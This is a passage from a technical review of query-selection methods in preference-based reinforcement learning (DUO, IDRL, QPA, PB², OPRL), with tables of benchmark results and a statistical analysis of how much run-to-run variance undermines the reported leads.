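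In that last step, DUO describes each pair by the predicted difference in reward at every time step, groups similar pairs into clusters, and keeps the pair closest to the centre of each cluster. The number of clusters adapts to the pairs, so a session with many repetitive candidates uses fewer queries and the budget lasts longer. Coverage selection in B-Pref instead compared raw states and did no better than random selection. Feng and colleagues suspect that selecting for variety in raw states mostly yields different kinds of bad behaviour.

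Feng and colleagues compared DUO with PEBBLE, QPA and three other methods, with an error-free simulated rater and five runs per task.

| Task | Query budget | DUO's result |
|---|---|---|
| Walker walking | 200 | Ahead of all five |
| Cheetah running | 200 | Slightly behind QPA |
| Quadruped walking | 1,000 | Far ahead, close to training on the true reward |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | Far ahead |
| Drawer Open | 4,000 | Far ahead |
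| Door Open | 4,000 or 5,000 (the paper gives both) | Same final success as the others, reached sooner with about 2,760 queries |
| Window Open | 400 | Far ahead |

DUO spreads its queries over a longer part of training, which alone could have given it an advantage in the comparison. On Quadruped walking, Feng and colleagues therefore stretched the other methods' schedules to match DUO's. All of them improved, but DUO still beat them. B-Pref had found that the timing of queries mattered little, but it had not tested a schedule like this one.

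Removing any one of DUO's three parts lowered performance, which is the most direct evidence that uncertainty and variety help even when the pool contains relevant behaviour. DUO also did well with the error-prone raters from B-Pref, except that QPA did slightly better on Quadruped with the rater that gets 10% of answers wrong.

The test with a human rater used only one person, who already knew the task and answered 150 queries for each method to teach Quadruped to stand and wave a hind leg. The robot trained with DUO did this in all ten trials, while the one trained with PEBBLE hardly stood up. The ten trials all used the same trained robot, so they are weak evidence of how a second training run would have gone.

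### Asking what would change the best policy

Current behaviour is only a rough guide to which answers matter. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) instead chooses questions that help identify the best policy. In its example, a robot with only four steps collects food for a person whose tastes it does not know. The board has a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. Only two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A rule based on recent behaviour would also skip the pear but might waste a question on the cherry.

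Their method, IDRL, keeps a probability distribution over reward functions. It samples several reward functions and trains a policy for each, which gives a set of policies that might be best. If $f^\pi(s)$ is how often policy $\pi$ visits state $s$, two policies' returns differ by

$$G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2) = \sum_s \big(f^{\pi_1}(s) - f^{\pi_2}(s)\big)\, r(s).$$

IDRL finds the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain, and picks the query whose answer should reduce that uncertainty most. The rewards of states that both policies visit equally often, such as the cherry, cancel out of that difference.

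Lindner and colleagues tested IDRL with robots that had to walk down a corridor and stop at a certain point. The simulated rater gave numerical scores to single clips. The candidate clips came from a fixed exploration policy, so every selection rule chose from the same kind of pool. The table shows regret, or how far the policy's return fell short of the best, after 20 queries.

| Selection rule | Swimmer robot | Ant robot |
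|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing queries by information gain about the reward did slightly worse than random selection, because it spread queries over the whole corridor. IDRL began with clips near the start and moved along the corridor as the policy did. It did not necessarily learn a more accurate reward function overall, and it took about 40 hours of computing time per experiment, compared with two or three for the other rules.

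On eight standard MuJoCo tasks with 1,400 comparisons, IDRL's results were again mixed. It learned faster on average over five runs per task. It clearly won on Hopper and tied on Walker, but did worse than random selection on HalfCheetah, the only task on which Lindner and colleagues had tuned its settings. They suspect that much of the variance comes from which pairs were available. IDRL added clips from its candidate policies to the pool, but it did better without them on Swimmer.

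*OPRIDE* (2026), a later method for fixed collections of recorded behaviour, follows the same principle by choosing queries for what they reveal about the best policy instead of the reward function.

Ellis and colleagues avoid training candidate policies. The designer supplies a function $f(w, w')$ that scores how alike two reward functions are in their consequences, for example whether they rank trajectories in the same way. The rule picks the query $Q$ that maximises

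$$\sum_{q} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\big[P(q \mid Q, w)\,P(q \mid Q, w')\,f(w,w')\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[P(q \mid Q, w)\big]},$$

where $q$ runs over the possible answers and $w$ and $w'$ are independent draws from the current distribution. In words, it chooses the question after which two reward functions drawn from the updated distribution would be most alike.

Suppose three reward functions are equally likely. A and B lead to the same behaviour and C leads to different behaviour, so let $f$ be 0 for two functions that lead to the same behaviour and −1 otherwise. One query would separate A from B and C, and another would separate C from A and B. An error-free answer to either provides 0.92 bits, so the two queries tie on information gain. Ellis and colleagues' rule gives −1/3 to the query that isolates A, since B and C might both remain, and 0 to the query that isolates C. The rule therefore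 selects the query that isolates C, and any uncertainty left after the answer doesn't affect behaviour.

Ellis and colleagues compared this rule with information gain in three simulations where the reward function had to work outside the setting in which the queries were asked. In one, raters judged a Sawyer robot arm feeding a patient, and the learned reward had to work for a different arm, the Jaco. In another, a reward for good writing learned from a veterinary forum on Reddit had to work on a philosophy forum. The new rule did better in all three. The setup favours the new rule, because information gain takes no account of where the reward will be used. The experiments also did not include random selection. The rule needs a distribution over a modest number of parameters, and Ellis and colleagues leave large neural networks to future work.

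### When the current policy is stuck

Hu and colleagues anticipated the objection that asking only about current behaviour discourages exploration. They note that soft actor-critic, which QPA builds on, already rewards the policy for varying its actions, and QPA did worse when they removed that incentive. But small variations around the current route may not lead the agent to a different one.

Driss and colleagues showed this in PointMaze, where a point must find its way around walls. They gave the same four initial answers to QPA and to their own method, which trains three policies to differ from one another. Both reward models learned to give high reward to the upper left of the maze, which is not the best region. QPA's agent was still going there after 20 queries. In the other method, one of the three policies found a better route by the twelfth query, and comparing its clips with those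 of the other two taught the shared reward model that the new route was better. QPA's pool held no clips from that route, so no answer could have favoured it.

The table gives average returns with standard deviations over five runs. Higher is better.

| Task and query budget | Three policies (PB²) | QPA | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D navigation, 4 queries | −211 ± 59 | −406 ± 165 | −324 ± 66 |
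| 2D navigation, 6 queries | −141 ± 49 | −285 ± 160 | −156 ± 41 |
| 2D navigation, 8 queries | −179 ± 71 | −235 ± 155 | −196 ± 96 |
| 2D navigation, 10 queries | −127 ± 19 | −112 ± 24 | −165 ± 71 |
| PointMaze, 8 queries | 19 ± 4 | 31 ± 37 | 33 ± 31 |
| PointMaze, 12 queries | 85 ± 45 | 64 ± 55 | 81 ± 63 |
| PointMaze, 16 queries | 132 ± 29 | 116 ± 19 | 91 ± 60 |
| PointMaze, 20 queries | 146 ± 29 | 111 ± 14 | 98 ± 53 |

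The navigation task is nearly the same as Hu and colleagues', with the same goal and reward but longer segments. At eight queries, the budget they tested, QPA scored 39 below PEBBLE. That gap is less than half its standard error, so it doesn't show that QPA is worse, but QPA's earlier advantage did not reappear. QPA's runs also varied far more than PEBBLE's at the smaller budgets, probably because a pool of recent clips depends heavily on where the first few answers led the agent.

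On four locomotion tasks with an error-free rater, QPA and PB² performed about equally. The true rewards in these tasks depend mostly on speed and posture, so a slightly better gait earns slightly more, and the agent can improve a lot through small local changes. When the rater guessed at random on pairs with returns within 10% of each other, PB² reached about 750 on Walker walking, while QPA reached about 400 and PEBBLE 350. Like QPA, PB² draws its queries from recent behaviour, but it defines "recent" more broadly.

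Another way to widen the pool is to explore near the current policy. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that reward models reliably judge behaviour similar to that in past queries but fail on the unfamiliar behaviour a policy tries next, and these errors mislead the next policy update. Their method sends the agent into poorly covered regions near its current behaviour and mixes familiar and unfamiliar clips in the queries. They report that it needs fewer answers than existing methods on continuous control tasks.

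Unlike QPA, *UBP2* ranks candidate pairs across the entire replay buffer, on the grounds that small local samples can miss very informative comparisons. This is compatible with QPA's ablation, in which old pairs wasted queries, because Hu and colleagues drew those pairs at random. UBP2 picks the old pairs with the highest combined score for predicted preference and uncertainty, so a promising clip that the agent produced once and has not repeated can still reach a rater.

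## The spread between training runs in nine control tasks

QPA draws its queries at random from the agent's latest behaviour, and it had the highest average score on all nine control tasks that Hu and colleagues tried. They trained each method five times per task, with an error-free simulated rater, and reported a standard deviation beside each average. The standard deviations give a rough idea of how much of the difference between environments could be due to chance.

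The table shows returns out of 1,000 for the six locomotion tasks and success rates in per cent for the three robot-arm tasks. SAC is soft actor-critic trained on the true reward, and the other three methods run the same algorithm on a learned reward. SURF extends PEBBLE by having the reward model label extra pairs when its prediction is confident. The last column divides QPA's lead over PEBBLE by the standard error of that lead, which is roughly how much the lead would vary between repeats of the experiment.

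| Task | Queries | SAC, true reward | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | QPA's lead over PEBBLE, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walking | 60 | 949 ± 22 | 205 ± 103 | 544 ± 105 | 672 ± 129 | 6.3 |
| Walker walking | 100 | 949 ± 22 | 389 ± 163 | 611 ± 171 | 803 ± 133 | 4.4 |
| Walker walking | 150 | 949 ± 22 | 571 ± 168 | 830 ± 38 | 862 ± 128 | 3.1 |
| Walker running | 100 | 832 ± 22 | 234 ± 147 | 400 ± 144 | 468 ± 153 | 2.5 |
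| Cheetah running | 60 | 812 ± 60 | 301 ± 144 | 379 ± 256 | 529 ± 59 | 3.3 |
| Cheetah running | 100 | 812 ± 60 | 521 ± 162 | 462 ± 168 | 653 ± 109 | 1.5 |
| Cheetah running | 140 | 812 ± 60 | 499 ± 204 | 591 ± 62 | 648 ± 65 | 1.6 |
| Quadruped walking | 1,000 | 925 ± 20 | 491 ± 301 | 458 ± 169 | 670 ± 302 | 0.9 |
| Quadruped running | 600 | 660 ± 129 | 167 ± 149 | 342 ± 103 | 404 ± 100 | 3.0 |
| Quadruped running | 1,000 | 660 ± 129 | 410 ± 114 | 431 ± 94 | 496 ± 139 | 1.1 |
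| Humanoid standing | 5,000 | 503 ± 86 | 28 ± 44 | 45 ± 78 | 79 ± 89 | 1.2 |
| Humanoid standing | 10,000 | 503 ± 86 | 385 ± 124 | 333 ± 166 | 467 ± 32 | 1.4 |
| Door Unlock | 2,000 | 100 ± 0 | 74 ± 38 | 51 ± 38 | 80 ± 38 | 0.3 |
| Drawer Open | 3,000 | 92 ± 17 | 58 ± 41 | 47 ± 43 | 65 ± 43 | 0.2 |
| Door Open | 3,000 | 100 ± 0 | 80 ± 40 | 50 ± 42 | 84 ± 15 | 0.3 |

### Two leads and their standard errors

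For two methods with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and five runs each, the standard error of the lead is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{5}}.$$

On Walker walking with 100 queries, QPA leads by 414 with a standard error of 94, so the lead is 4.4 standard errors. On Quadruped walking, it leads by 179 with a standard error of 191, so the lead is 0.9 standard errors. With five runs per method, a lead is significant at the 5% level in a t-test when it exceeds about 2.3 standard errors, as six of the fifteen entries do. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, advise a stricter threshold for many comparisons at once. For fifteen comparisons, it is a little over 4 standard errors, and only the leads on Walker walking with 60 and 100 queries exceed it.

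These calculations are approximate because Hu and colleagues calculated each standard deviation over the five runs and the final evaluations together. Evaluation noise is probably the smaller part of the spread. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, trained agents on similar simulated robots and found that this noise was small compared with the differences between runs.

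The number of runs that each method needs to establish a lead of $\Delta$ is roughly

$$n \approx 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{s^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{s^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5% and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real lead. For Quadruped walking, $s = 301$ and $\Delta = 179$, so each method needs about 45 runs. If the true lead is 179, an experiment with five runs detects it about 13% of the time. On Walker walking with 100 queries, four runs are enough. If people answered the queries at the speed of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, 45 runs with 1,000 queries each would take 45 hours of rating for one method.

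The estimate of 45 may be too low, since standard deviations from five runs are too small on average. In an example from Colas and colleagues, an experimenter who knows the true spread would choose 17 runs, and one whose pilot study underestimated it by 40% would choose 7.

### Whether QPA helps more on some tasks than on others

The table is only weak evidence that choosing recent behaviour helps on Walker but not on Quadruped, because the two leads differ by 235 and the standard error of that difference is 213. All six locomotion tasks can be tested together, using the larger budget for Quadruped running and Humanoid and 100 queries for Walker and Cheetah. If QPA's true lead over PEBBLE were the same on all six, about 158 points, chance alone would scatter the measured leads as widely as in the table about 6% of the time. This figure treats the standard deviations as exact and would be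 higher if it allowed for their error. Most of the scatter comes from one task, Walker walking.

The evidence that QPA beats the other two methods in general is much better. If all three were equally good, QPA would come first on all nine tasks about once in 20,000 such experiments. (Hu and colleagues did set the size of QPA's pool separately for the arm tasks, which may have helped it there.)

The ranking of PEBBLE and SURF changes with the task. SURF leads in all four Walker entries, by 166 to 339 points, and PEBBLE leads on all three arm tasks, by 11 to 30 percentage points. None of the arm-task leads exceeds 1.2 standard errors, so the reversal may not be real. On Cheetah running, PEBBLE leads with 100 queries and SURF leads with 60 and 140. Both methods choose their queries by disagreement, so query selection does not explain these shifts.

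### One failed run in five

On the arm tasks, a run seems to either learn the task or fail at it. PEBBLE's unrounded score on Door Open is 79.6 ± 39.8, which is what four runs with success rates near 99.5% and one run with 0% would give. SAC's 91.6 ± 16.8 on Drawer Open fits four perfect runs and one run at 58%. Both matches assume that the standard deviation was calculated from five run averages by dividing by five instead of four, which makes it about 11% too small. If the locomotion figures were calculated the same way, the 4.4 standard errors on Walker walking become 3.9.

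PEBBLE's single failed run accounts for QPA's whole lead on Door Open. PEBBLE's other four runs averaged about 99.5%, while QPA's five runs averaged 84%. QPA therefore has the higher mean, but PEBBLE has the higher interquartile mean. These results favor PEBBLE for a user who can train several policies and keep the best, though a user who can train only one might prefer QPA.

Five runs give a poor estimate of a failure rate. Suppose two identical methods each have a 20% chance of failing completely in each run and otherwise succeed every time. Their success rates would differ by 20 points or more in 68% of five-run comparisons. QPA leads by 5 to 7 points on the arm tasks, and confirming any one of those leads would take roughly 600 runs of each method.

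### What the query budget does to the lead

On most of the locomotion tasks that Hu and colleagues tested with several query budgets, QPA's lead over PEBBLE shrinks as the budget grows. On Walker walking, the lead is 467 points with 60 queries, 414 with 100 and 292 with 150. On Quadruped running, it falls from 237 points with 600 queries to 86 with 1,000, so a study that tested only one of these budgets would report QPA's return as either 2.4 or 1.2 times PEBBLE's. Extra answers help PEBBLE more because QPA is already closer to the return from training on the true reward.

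Humanoid standing is at the opposite end of the range. With 5,000 queries, every method scored below 80, while SAC trained on the true reward scored 503. QPA's 79 was almost three times PEBBLE's 28, but both were far below SAC's score. With 10,000 queries, the methods scored between 333 and 467. The choice of queries makes little visible difference when the budget is too small for any of the methods to learn the task or large enough for all of them to learn it.

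The budgets range from 60 queries on Walker to 10,000 on Humanoid, and Hu and colleagues stopped querying at the same point as earlier work. The budgets may run out at different stages of learning, which likely explains some of the variation between environments in papers on query selection. The effect of budget size is also noisy. For example, PEBBLE scored 521 on Cheetah with 100 queries and 499 with 140.

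### How often identical methods look different

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one standard algorithm ten times on a simulated cheetah, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test gave $p = 0.0016$. There are 126 ways to make such a split, and Henderson and colleagues do not explain how they chose theirs, so the result shows that such a difference can occur but not how often.

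Colas and colleagues measured how often statistical tests find differences that don't exist. They repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and tested for a difference. With five runs per group, a test based on bootstrap intervals falsely found a difference about 10% of the time, twice the intended rate. The rate for Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have unequal spreads, was only slightly above 5%. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 runs for the bootstrap. The B-Pref comparison of six selection rules used bootstrap intervals from ten runs on one task, so those intervals may be too narrow.

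Agarwal and colleagues get more information from a few runs by bootstrapping across many tasks at once, though they warn that the bootstrap is less useful for a single task. Even with this method, they estimate that reliable median scores on their Atari benchmark would take 50 to 100 runs. They also re-examined nine methods on the DeepMind Control Suite, the source of Hu and colleagues' locomotion tasks. Most did not consistently rank above the methods they were claimed to improve on.

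*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, gives a reason to stop at five runs. In 20 runs on each of eight environments, the half-width of the 95% confidence interval fell from about 90% of the mean with two runs to 40% with three and 22% with five. More runs narrowed it little on most tasks. But the right number depends on the algorithm and the task. For QPA on Quadruped walking, the half-width with five runs is about 56% of the mean, while QPA's lead over PEBBLE is 27% of that mean.

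### Where the spread comes from

Results can vary between training runs because of the queries drawn, the reward model's starting weights or the reinforcement learning itself, and the feedback loop between policy and reward can amplify the variation from all three.

The SAC column, which shows results with the true reward, gives a rough measure of how much of the spread comes from reinforcement learning alone. On Walker walking with 100 queries, the standard deviation is 22 for SAC and 133 for QPA, so SAC's variance is less than 3% of QPA's. On Quadruped running with 1,000 queries, the standard deviations are 129 and 139, so reinforcement learning alone could account for most of the spread. The Walker comparison understates reinforcement learning's share because SAC scores 949 out of 1,000 there and has little room to vary. A policy with a score near the middle of the scale might vary more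 even with a perfect reward function.

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran SAC and another common algorithm, PPO, 100 times on each of 59 control tasks with the true reward. On 21 tasks where the algorithms could learn, the middle 90% of SAC runs covered 20% of the possible score range on average. In their supervised learning experiments, such as image recognition, that figure never exceeded 5%. About 32% of the score distributions were consistent with a bell curve, and some had two peaks. On one task, about 30% of PPO runs failed, and a band of one standard deviation around the mean did not include them. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend plotting every run and reporting the 5th and 95th percentiles.

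*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* compares the sources of this variation to nature (how an agent starts) and nurture (the experience it then receives). To test the two, Bjorck and colleagues started pairs of runs with the same network weights and the same first experience, and left the rest to chance. The paired runs' scores hardly correlated, so a good or bad start explains little, at least for agents that learn from camera images. Much of the variance came from runs that failed early and never recovered, most clearly on Walker. The failing networks pushed the robot's motors to their limits, where the learning signal almost vanishes.

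Bjorck and colleagues changed the networks to prevent this, made a few other fixes, and cut the average standard deviation on 21 tasks by more than a factor of three. The number of runs needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so a threefold cut would reduce the 45 runs for Quadruped walking to about five. The reduction may not carry over to QPA, which uses SAC. Tanaka and Mahmood found that a similar fix narrowed the spread between PPO runs but left the spread between SAC runs mostly unchanged.

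McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) ran the closest experiments on the reward model in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. In a small two-room environment, they learned a reward function, froze it, and trained new agents on it. With a single reward network, some new agents did much better than the original agent and almost as many did much worse, some with returns near zero. With an ensemble of five, every new agent did at least as well as the original. The networks gave spuriously high rewards in the room that the original agent seldom visited, and averaging five of them reduced these errors. The original agents, which trained alongside the reward model, did about equally well with one network or five. QPA's single reward network therefore probably doesn't explain much of the spread in the table, though it could matter to someone who trains new agents on the learned reward.

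McKinney and colleagues also showed that the policy strongly affects which clips the rater compares. On a simulated cheetah, they kept the number of comparisons fixed and let the agent train for longer between them. The agent's return rose, but the clips shown to the simulated rater came almost entirely from high-reward behaviour, and new agents trained on the resulting reward did worse. A lucky early discovery in one run could similarly narrow the range of clips compared later in that run.

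That experiment had a design that could split the spread into parts. For each setting they learned ten reward functions and trained five new agents on each. If $G$ is an agent's return and $\hat r$ the learned reward, then

$$\text{Var}(G) = \text{Var}_{\hat r}\big(\mathbb{E}[G \mid \hat r]\big) + \mathbb{E}_{\hat r}\big[\text{Var}(G \mid \hat r)\big].$$

The first term of the sum is the spread from learning different rewards, and the second is the spread that remains when the reward is fixed. McKinney and colleagues reported overall means and confidence intervals but did not calculate these two terms. None of these studies redrew only the queries while keeping everything else fixed, so the random choice of queries is the source of spread with the least evidence.

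The table also doesn't show that choosing better queries makes training more consistent. QPA's standard deviation is smaller than PEBBLE's in nine entries and larger in six. Standard deviations estimated from five runs are also imprecise. If results are normally distributed, a measured value of 133 is compatible with a true standard deviation from about 80 to 380.

### Repeating preference-based experiments

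A fixed random seed can make a run repeatable. In *GzDRL* (2026), whose simulator always responds identically to the same actions, five runs with one seed produced the same learning curve, while the curves from five runs with different seeds varied widely. Agarwal and colleagues point out that fixing the seed does not show whether a method would do as well with another seed, and that some methods may benefit more than others from the chosen seeds.

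*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* provides the most direct recent test for learned rewards. The researchers trained new policies from fresh seeds on reward functions they had corrected with preferences. The policies performed near-optimally in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, but performance in the glucose task deteriorated when the new policy trained for much longer than the original.

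That test evaluates the finished reward function and does not compare ways of choosing queries. The closest thing to a replication of QPA's results comes from Driss and colleagues and Feng and colleagues, who reran QPA five times per task as a baseline for their own methods. QPA's lead over PEBBLE on the eight-query navigation task did not reappear in Driss and colleagues' version.

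## Fixed datasets: sixteen tasks from the D4RL collection

When behaviour is recorded in advance, raters' answers can't affect which clips are available for later queries. Every query pairs two segments from a fixed dataset, and the policy trains on the same recordings without acting in the environment again. All selection rules therefore choose from the same clips, which should make them easier to compare. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) compared five ways of choosing queries on tasks from D4RL, a public collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning. On most of those tasks, though, a policy trained without any reward information did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward, so a good score is weak evidence that the queries were well chosen.

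### From recorded clips to a policy

In each round, Shin and colleagues' method, OPRL (offline preference-based reward learning), scores random pairs of segments from the dataset, sends the highest-scoring ones to the rater and refits the reward model. When the queries run out, the reward model labels every recorded step with a reward, and an offline reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the labeled data. On the maze tasks, OPRL began with 5 random pairs and added 1 per round. On the simulated cheetah, it began with 50 and added 10 per round.

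An offline algorithm has to stay close to the recorded actions. It cannot try an unrecorded action to see what happens, so if it overestimates the value of one, no new experience corrects the mistake. The main algorithm in these experiments, advantage-weighted regression (AWR), imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those that turned out well. It chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises

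$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\left[\log \pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(s,a)-V(s)}{\lambda}\right)\right],$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the dataset, $R(s,a)$ is the total reward that followed action $a$ in the recording, $V(s)$ is the average total from state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the outcome counts. An action that did better than average by $\lambda$ gets a weight of 2.7, and one that did worse by $\lambda$ gets 0.37.

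### Training with a reward of zero

If every reward is zero, then $R$ and $V$ are zero too, so every recorded action gets a weight of 1 and AWR copies the data. Copying works well if an expert produced the data, and poorly if the data show random behaviour or many different tasks.

A constant reward gives equally long recordings the same total. But a simulated hopping robot's episode ends when it falls, so a constant positive reward favours the recordings in which it stayed up longest. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their robot tasks because they reveal information about the goal.

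Shin and colleagues replaced the true reward with zero, and then with its average over the dataset, on 17 D4RL tasks. They repeated the test with four offline algorithms, including BEAR and CQL. The table shows some of the returns. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, and "medium-replay" data from everything that policy did while it was learning.

| Dataset | Algorithm | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward |
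|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, expert | BEAR | 11,329 | 11,269 | 10,628 |
| Halfcheetah, medium | AWR | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 |
| Hopper, medium | AWR | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-replay | AWR | 4,138 | 3,935 | 3,830 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-replay | CQL | 5,603 | 1,145 | −512 |
| Maze, medium size | AWR | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 |

On the expert recordings, BEAR with a reward of zero kept 94% of the return it earned with the true reward. In the maze data, a ball moves between random places, so copying its movements does not take it to the goal, and the return drops sharply without a reward. The algorithm matters as well as the data. In the two medium-replay rows, AWR hardly needed the reward on a dataset where CQL failed without it.

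To find tasks that could test a learned reward, Shin and colleagues measured how much of AWR's advantage came from the reward. They compared its return with the true reward against three baselines: a constant reward, a zero reward and a random policy. They took the gap between the true-reward return and the best baseline, then divided it by the gap between the true-reward return and the worst baseline. Only five of the 17 tasks reached their threshold of 20%, and two of those are doubtful. Halfcheetah-random reached 20.0%, but AWR earned a return of only 11 there with the true reward, while CQL earned 3,141 from the same data. The Kitchen returns are around 0.3, so rounding and chance can change the percentage a lot.

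### Five selection methods on sixteen tasks

The researchers estimated uncertainty with either an ensemble of seven reward networks or dropout, which switches off random units in a single network so that repeated passes give different predictions. With each estimate, they selected pairs by disagreement or by information gain, and they compared all four combinations with random selection. An error-free simulated rater answered the queries.

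Each entry in the table is the average of three runs. A score of 100 matches AWR trained on the true reward, and 0 matches a random policy. The second column shows the share of AWR's advantage that came from the reward.

| Task | Due to the reward | Random | Ensemble disagreement | Ensemble information gain | Dropout disagreement | Dropout information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, small | 87% | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
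| Maze, medium | 86% | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| Flow Merge | 58% | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Kitchen-complete | 25% | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |
| Halfcheetah-random | 20% | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Kitchen-mixed | 17% | 110.0 | 120.0 | 96.7 | 110.0 | 90.0 |
| Halfcheetah-medium-expert | 11% | 111.4 | 91.0 | 112.8 | 86.0 | 113.9 |
| Halfcheetah-medium-replay | 5% | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 96.2 | 94.0 |
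| Halfcheetah-medium | 3% | 102.2 | 103.0 | 100.7 | 94.4 | 99.1 |
| Hopper-medium-expert | 1% | 81.2 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 90.0 | 84.3 |
| Halfcheetah-expert | 0% | 104.3 | 176.4 | 124.6 | 86.0 | 129.3 |
| Hopper-random | 0% | 81.9 | 86.7 | 64.7 | 72.0 | 75.1 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 0% | 97.8 | 98.4 | 103.5 | 94.6 | 97.3 |
| Hopper-medium | 0% | 90.4 | 93.6 | 91.7 | 89.4 | 92.0 |
| Hopper-expert | 0% | 69.0 | 93.2 | 122.4 | 94.0 | 100.4 |
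| Kitchen-partial | 0% | 91.2 | 111.8 | 117.6 | 126.5 | 97.1 |

Ensemble disagreement beat random selection on 14 of the 16 tasks. It lost on Halfcheetah-medium-expert and on Flow Merge, where the policy directs traffic at a motorway junction. Shin and colleagues write that it won on all five reward-sensitive tasks, but Flow Merge is one of the five and their table shows the loss. Information gain with the ensemble beat random selection on ten tasks. With dropout instead of the ensemble, disagreement won on four tasks and tied on one, and information gain won on six.

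The hopper-expert results give a rough idea of the noise. AWR did at least as well there with a constant reward as with the true one, so the choice of queries should hardly matter, yet the five methods' scores range from 69.0 to 122.4. On the five reward-sensitive tasks, disagreement scored 15 to 25 points above or below random selection, which is less than half that spread. The noise may be smaller on the mazes, but three runs are too few to measure it.

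Ensemble disagreement's largest lead over random selection, 72 points on Halfcheetah-expert, is also misleading. It equals about 540 in return. AWR earned only 468 on that dataset with the true reward, while BEAR earned 11,329, so the lead is about 5% of the return the data can support.

If the two rules were equally good, disagreement would win at least 14 of the 16 tasks by chance only about 0.2% of the time. Oddly, it won 10 of the 11 tasks where the reward matters little, as well as 4 of the 5 where it matters more. The reward may matter slightly more in those 11 tasks than the zero-reward test suggests, or the ensemble may help for reasons unrelated to its queries.

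Shin and colleagues also reported interquartile means, which for three runs equal the average of the mean and the median. Disagreement led by that measure on all 15 tasks they listed, which excluded Flow Merge. But its lead shrank from 15 points to 7 on the small maze, from 15 to 1 on the medium maze, and from 18 to 2 on Halfcheetah-random. One or two bad runs with random selection probably produced much of the original lead on the mazes.

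### More accurate rewards and worse policies

Like Zhou and Biyik, Shin and colleagues found that a more accurate reward model did not always lead to a better policy. They measured each reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs. After ten rounds on Flow Merge, the model trained on disagreement queries was 88.1% accurate and the one trained on random queries 84.1%, but the random queries led to the better policy. Selecting by disagreement with dropout gave more accurate reward models than random selection in all six environments tested, though the resulting policies usually scored lower.

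Changing the offline algorithm also reversed the ranking. When CQL trained the policies instead of AWR, ensemble disagreement scored below random selection on both mazes (54.8 against 87.0 on the small one and 33.1 against 41.1 on the medium one). Ensemble information gain scored 100.4 and 115.4, respectively. The mazes are the two tasks that depend most on the reward, so AWR's results there are weak evidence that disagreement works well in general. Shin and colleagues suggest that the way queries are chosen interacts with the way the policy learns.

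Some tasks do need a learned reward, because the recordings never show the full behaviour. One of the researchers used recordings of a ball moving between random points to teach an agent to circle a maze counter-clockwise. In another test, a pole on a cart stayed balanced for an average of 23 of 200 steps in 1,000 random recordings, and for 111 steps under the trained policy. These tests show that OPRL can combine pieces of old behaviour into new behaviour, but they did not include random selection of trajectory pairs.

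### Six people and the size of the pool

Shin and colleagues also asked six people to teach a goal location in the medium maze. Retraining an ensemble between questions would have kept them waiting, so each person first answered 100 randomly drawn queries. Each selection method then used 15 of those answers. Training on the true reward gave a return of 134.6.

| Answers available | Random | Ensemble disagreement | Ensemble information gain | Dropout disagreement | Dropout information gain |
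|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's 100 (average of six people) | 120 | 118 | 117 | 106 | 110 |
| All six people's 600 | 122.5 | 122.6 | 103.6 | 106.2 | 106.9 |

Random selection did better than disagreement for four of the six people, and the two rules tied on the pooled answers. Random selection also did better with these people's answers than with those of the error-free simulated rater, which led to a return of about 109 on this maze. That suggests the simulated result was partly bad luck.

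Shin and colleagues attribute the ties to the small pools. A selection rule can only beat random choice if the pool contains pairs that are much better than average, and the best pairs in a larger pool are further above average. If the value of a pair's answer follows a bell curve, the best 15 pairs average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean in a pool of 100, about 2.3 in a pool of 600, and about 4.0 in the pool of 150,000 that Zhou and Biyik used. A full dataset of a million recorded steps, cut into 50-step segments, makes about 200 million pairs.

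This calculation assumes that the rule ranks the pairs correctly. A larger pool also contains more pairs that score highly for a bad reason, such as near-ties that a person cannot judge, and a rule that favours such pairs will select more of them. The six-person study supports the pool-size explanation only weakly. When the number of answers rose from 100 to 600, disagreement went from 2 points behind to level, while information gain fell from 117 to 104.

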